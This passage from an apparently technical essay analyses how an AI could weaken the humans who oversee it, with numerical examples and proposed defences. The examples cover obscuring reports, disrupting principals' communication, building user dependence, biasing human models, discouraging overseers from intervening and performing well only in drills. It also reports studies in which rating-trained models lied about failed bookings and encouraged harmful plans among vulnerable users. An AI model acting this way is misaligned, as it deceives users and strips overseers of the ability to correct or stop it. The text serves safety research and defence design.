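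Suppose that finishing the project is worth 1 to the AI and that it subtracts 0.05 for the effort of obscuring its reports. If the penalty doesn't reflect the change, the AI gains 0.325 − 0.05 = 0.275 by obscuring them. If the penalty equals the true increase in its power, the AI loses 0.05 by obscuring its reports and does better to leave them alone.

A model that captures only part of the effect may not be enough. If it predicts that noticing will fall to 0.5, the penalty is 0.118 and the AI still has a net gain of 0.157. To remove that gain, the designers would have to multiply the penalty by more than 2.3, and they couldn't work out that factor without knowing how wrong their model was.

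The AI can exploit communication in the same way. Its power is 0.161 when the principals warn each other. If it breaks their messaging system, its power rises to 0.530, but under a model that assumes perfect coordination, it stays at 0. Breaking the messaging system and obscuring the reports together raises the AI's power by 0.694, more than the sum of the separate effects (0.369 and 0.250), so a designer who assessed each change alone would underestimate the combined damage.

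In these examples, the AI weakens the real principals in ways the model leaves out. It could instead bias the model so that people look more capable than they are. It could also leave both the principals and the model unchanged, and hold power that only the modelled principals would take back.

### Weakening the real principals

Obscure reports might arouse suspicion, but growing reliance on an AI can just feel convenient. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. In each round, the AI either gives its most helpful answer, which leaves ε unchanged, or gives a slightly less helpful one that makes her more dependent:

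new ε = ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance. In Oberman's full model, reliance can also fade. The AI's reward is her approval, which rises with ε because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less.

In the numerical example, a message that builds dependence immediately lowers the AI's approval by 0.1. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The AI values each round at 0.95 times the one before, so the extra approval is worth 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds, less than the 0.1 lost. Over 16 rounds it is worth 0.102, which is more than the loss. If the sessions never end and reliance never fades, the AI builds dependence for 64 rounds, until she follows its advice about 47% of the time.

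A check at launch would miss this, because ε starts at 0 and no single message changes it much. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. So we shouldn't expect real assistants to change their behaviour at the sixteenth message. More generally, an AI that builds reliance gives something up early on, and it gains overall only if the relationship lasts long enough.

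#### Users who are easier to exploit

Language models can learn to exploit people selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see the error. They gave better ratings when the model told them the booking had succeeded, so it learned to lie about this.

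In another task, users discussed personal problems. Most rewarded good advice, but a few gullible or overdependent users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else appropriately. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before this training.

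Targeting like this could cause a human model based on averages to underestimate an AI's power. Suppose that one of a company's 50 employees is susceptible, and an AI reduces her chance of noticing a problem from 0.6 to 0. The average across the company falls only to 0.588, which raises the AI's measured power from 0.530 to 0.544. But if she is one of the three people with access to the stop control, the AI's real power rises to 0.770.

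The 2% is not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable, because no real users took part in the experiments and Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected problems. But harmful behaviour also increased when they trained larger models from another family. The results are good evidence that training on ratings can produce selective manipulation even if nobody intends it.

#### What people expect of each other

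An AI could also weaken a group without misleading anyone about its own behaviour. In the stop game, a principal should press if she expects each of the others to press with probability above 3/7 (about 0.43). If all three put this probability at 0.5, they all press and the AI's power is 0. If the AI persuades them that the probability is 0.4, nobody presses and its power is 1. A human model that covered only each person's skill and knowledge of the AI would not capture this change.

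Even the AI that Heitzig and Potham propose, which is designed to increase human power, might mislead people about each other. An AI trying to avoid being stopped would have a more direct reason to do so.

### When a helpful AI hides information

Designers who forbid an AI to reduce what people can observe could prevent useful help, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They study an AI and a human who have exactly the same goals but may each know things the other doesn't. An action is *observation interference* if another action would have given the human strictly more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

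In one example, a human wants to install one of ten versions of a software package and looks at a list of available versions. Only the AI knows which ones are compatible with her other software, and it can't send her a message. It helps her most by removing the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides an available version from her, but if she knows that the AI removes only incompatible versions and leaves the rest, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

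Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI and human can always do as well as possible without interference if we judge the AI's whole policy in this way. They also prove that the AI doesn't need to hide individual items if it can tell the human everything it knows. If the human knows the AI's policy, interference may leave her less certain but doesn't have to give her false beliefs. The principals in a refusal test have less protection, because an AI that resists them may keep its policy secret.

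An AI might also interfere to learn what someone wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two similar computers, and her choice reveals nothing about a more important preference. The AI can make one of them look like a different type of computer to find out which type to choose for her later. If the user and the AI can communicate freely, the AI doesn't need to do this.

Human error is another reason. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her the full manual page, with the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. From the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average. She is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value between the settings is larger.

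| Her reliability β | Average result with the summary | Average result with the full page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |

The AI should show her the summary if β is 1 and the full page if β is 0.1. An AI that overestimated her reliability would therefore hide information that would have helped her.

Underestimating people can also lead an AI to hide too much from them. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing between five products. She could observe only one of the two qualities that determined a product's value. The AI could observe the other quality for two of the products, and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which meant choosing for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding that many removed information she could have used. An AI that underestimated her competence could therefore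 take the decision away from her while trying to help.

### Biasing the human model

An AI that can't change people may still be able to influence estimates of their abilities. If designers use such an estimate to penalise the AI's power, the AI benefits when the estimate is too high. But an estimate that is too low gives the AI more freedom if it uses the estimate to decide when to consult people.

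In *The Off-Switch Game*, where the human is rational, the benefit of keeping the switch shrinks as the AI becomes more confident about whether its action is good. We can add human error to see when the AI should stop consulting her. Suppose that an action is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and that the AI thinks it is bad with probability b. The human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Then

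value of waiting for her = 1 − b − e

value of acting at once = 1 − 2b

The AI should consult a person before acting only if her error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If the action has a 10% chance of being bad, the AI should consult someone who errs 5% of the time but not someone who errs 15% of the time. If biased records raised its estimate of a reliable overseer's error rate from 5% to 15%, the AI would stop consulting her even though it was still trying to help her.

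An AI's model of people can become biased without the AI tampering with anything. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models and "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. For example, if an AI's reward is its own estimate of people's power, an optimistic model of people raises that reward, so training might favour optimism. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

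The choice of goals can create the same bias. Suppose a person has four possible goals and can certainly attain two of them but cannot attain the others. Her individual power, in Heitzig and Potham's measure, is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. One of the attainable goals is to receive a printed report, which she could always have had on any of four colours of paper. If someone counts each colour as a separate goal, she has five attainable goals and her measured power rises to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, although her situation hasn't changed.

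Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list of goals. But people's measured power would then depend on how finely the world model distinguishes states. If the AI helped build that model, it could raise people's measured power by adding distinctions that nobody cared about.

### Power that only the modelled principals would take back

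If the human model is already wrong, an AI can exploit the error without influencing anyone. Suppose it can control a company's payments through either of two accounts, one that a clerk can freeze in a single step and one that takes thirty. An idealised clerk would always succeed, so the AI's measured power is 0 with either account. But a clerk who gets 95% of steps right would usually fail to freeze the account that takes thirty. A penalty on measured power therefore gives the AI no reason to choose the account that is easier to freeze.

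The more plans an AI considers, the more likely it is to find one that the human model gets badly wrong. If the model is badly wrong about 1% of plans, an AI that picks a plan at random will rarely benefit, but an AI that considers 100 unrelated plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error. It may then choose that plan because the error makes it look harmless.

Penalising gains in power is difficult even with a good human model, because an AI with consistent beliefs can foresee gaining control of an account without expecting its power to rise. Designers can detect the gain by comparing the AI's power with a simpler forecast, but that forecast leaves out some of what the AI knows, perhaps including how people are likely to react.

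#### An override that nobody uses

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even an AI with a benevolent goal might want to keep people from overriding it. Clark distinguishes people's *capacity* to intervene from their *propensity* to do so. If a switch works but nobody would ever press it, people have the capacity to intervene but their propensity is 0, and testing only the switch would not reveal the loss of control.

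An AI that values human welfare has no reason to eliminate humanity, but it might still influence the few people who can override it. Suppose 100 overseers control an AI that serves a million people. If everyone's welfare is equal at the start, then even influence that destroyed all of the overseers' welfare would reduce total welfare by only about 0.01%. If the AI expects the overseers' interventions to reduce total welfare by more than that, its goal may favour making them less likely to intervene.

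This argument depends on demanding conditions: the AI must add up welfare across people, the harm must fall only on the overseers, and the AI must expect no benefit from being corrected. It fails if living under an unaccountable AI makes everybody worse off, or if the AI treats personal autonomy as a limit it must never cross. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them alert, however few overseers there are. Clark also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common AIs with such settled goals are.

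Influencing overseers is also less worthwhile if they rarely intervene. Let v be the probability that they intervene and L the loss to the AI's goal if they do. If influencing them costs c and works with probability q, it can pay only if

v × L > c / q

With L at 100, c at 2 and q at 1/2, influence is no longer worthwhile for the AI once v falls below 0.04. This limits how far the AI would go, but overseers who almost never intervene may already have lost control in practice.

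### Testing a range of human models

Designers who aren't sure how capable the principals are can calculate the AI's power under several human models and use the highest figure. This is a cautious way to decide whether to deploy a system, but it can fail when the figure is used to penalise the AI for having power. If the range includes helpless principals, the highest figure is always 1, so weakening people doesn't increase the penalty.

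A better penalty equals the largest increase in the AI's power under any of the models. Suppose designers consider three predictions for what happens if the AI makes its reports harder to read: noticing stays at 0.6, falls to 0.5 or falls to 0.3. The AI's power would then rise by 0, 0.118 or 0.325 respectively. A penalty of 0.325 would deter the AI from making its reports harder to read, even if nobody knew which prediction was right.

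The main objection is that this could also deter useful work. Almost any change to a report might reduce noticing under some model, and sometimes every option looks harmful. In the manual page example, the summary is worse if β is 0.1 and the full page is worse if β is 1. Designers therefore have to decide which models are plausible enough to include. The AI can exploit the models they leave out, but including too many may leave it unable to help anyone.

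### Updating the model from drills

Drills with real people can replace some of these guesses. If testers hold unannounced drills before and after the AI changes its reports, they can measure the drop in the probability of noticing, from 0.6 to 0.3. They may also discover problems that nobody thought to model, such as an alarm that goes to a former employee.

An AI that recognises a drill could help the principals do unusually well in it. If its reports were so clear that each principal noticed with probability 0.9, the testers would estimate its power at 0.191, while its power in normal work would still be 0.530. One defence is to use reports the AI has already written for real work. It can't improve those afterwards, so it could look easy to stop only if it always wrote clearly, which is what the designers want.

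Drills also give limited evidence. If the principals stop the AI in 20 out of 20 independent drills, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of escaping is still about 14%. People may also improve with practice, as Xiong did against Leela, and then forget what they learned if the next drill is a year away.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that retraining an AI after each newly discovered exploit can't reliably stop it from exploiting weaknesses that nobody foresaw. Testers face the same limitation if they correct their model of people only after failed drills.

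In the experiments on user ratings, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the conversations about personal problems, adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The safety examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

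### Penalising damage to knowledge and communication

Designers could instead penalise an AI directly whenever people notice less or find it harder to communicate. In the three-principal example, this would work even if the power measure assumed idealised principals, because the fall in noticing from 0.6 to 0.3 would itself trigger a penalty.

Under Emmons and colleagues' definition, a long report is at least as informative as a short one if it includes everything in the short one. An AI could therefore bury a warning in hundreds of pages of accurate detail without committing observation interference. To detect this, testers would have to measure what the principals understand as well as what information they receive, which they could do by asking the principals questions about the AI's work.

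A strict ban on interference would also forbid the helpful summary and the filtered software list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an AI could tell users when it is interfering and let them override the interference. For example, it could show the summary by default and link to the full manual page. This would help a user who wants the details, but not a busy user who never opens the link.

Garber and colleagues proved that giving people more information can make even a helpful AI defer to them less often, so designers who provide it would still need to check that the AI obeys a request to stop.

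#### Beliefs and values

Heitzig and Potham propose penalising an AI for differences between people's beliefs about each other and the AI's own predictions. This works badly if the predictions are wrong. Suppose that each principal in the stop game expects the others to press with probability 0.6, so all three press. If the AI's model puts the probability at 0.3, the AI can reduce its penalty by persuading them to believe 0.3 as well. Then nobody presses, which seems to confirm their new belief.

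It is even harder to say which changes in people's values an AI should avoid. Designers might penalise any difference between the values people end up with and the ones they would have had if the AI had done nothing. This would discourage brainwashing, but also discussing philosophy with someone who wants to reconsider her views. It might even stop the AI from protecting her against another person's manipulation, because that manipulation would have changed her values if the AI had done nothing.

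Designers could avoid some of these problems by penalising only changes that people would object to if they understood how the AI had caused them. But that requires another prediction about people, and an AI could exploit errors in it.

### Keeping the model beyond the AI's influence

An independent team could build the human model from evidence that the AI can't alter and store it where the AI can't change it. This would make the model harder to bias, but the AI could still weaken people or exploit the team's existing errors. For example, if the model permanently fixes people's probability of noticing at 0.6, the AI can't change that value, but the team can't use the model to detect that people have started to notice less.

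The AI should not be able to change the rule that predicts how people respond, but the rule must take the AI's behaviour into account. Heitzig and Potham's human policy function can work this way, because its predictions can depend on what the AI has already done. The function would still have to predict correctly that people notice less when reports are harder to understand.

#### Limiting influence directly

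Designers can also limit an AI's influence on people instead of just trying to predict it. Oberman studies two ways to do this. A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever the AI does. A *reset* returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds.

A cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose through it, but the AI may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting reliance soon enough removes that reason. In Oberman's numerical example, resetting it to 0 after 15 rounds is enough. A real reset could achieve less than the one in the model, because wiping an AI's memory doesn't erase a person's habit of trusting it. Neither caps nor resets reverse decisions that people have already made on the AI's advice, and both can make the AI less useful.

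They also do not stop people from losing skills they no longer practise. Oberman points out that the people who enforce a cap may rely on AI themselves, so the cap may be less independent than it looks.

#### Making the AI more cautious

Another approach is to limit how strongly an AI favours the plan with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham's AI chooses each plan with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ × score), where the score is the long-term human power the AI expects, in bits. A higher βᵣ makes it favour the highest-scoring plan more strongly.

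Suppose 99 plans have a correct score of 0, and a mistake in the human model gives a 100th, harmful plan a score of 5 bits. The AI chooses the harmful plan 91% of the time if βᵣ is 2, but only 24% of the time if βᵣ is 1. However, with βᵣ at 1, the AI would also choose a plan that really was worth 5 bits only 24% of the time.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the AI plan as if it might stop working or turn against people at any time. This would give it a reason not to make people dependent on it or hold power that they couldn't take back from a hostile system. This could help with the complicated payment account, because a clerk who struggled to freeze the account would be in danger if the AI became hostile. But the AI would still have to predict whether she could freeze it. If the AI assumed that she never made mistakes, it would predict no danger from keeping the account.
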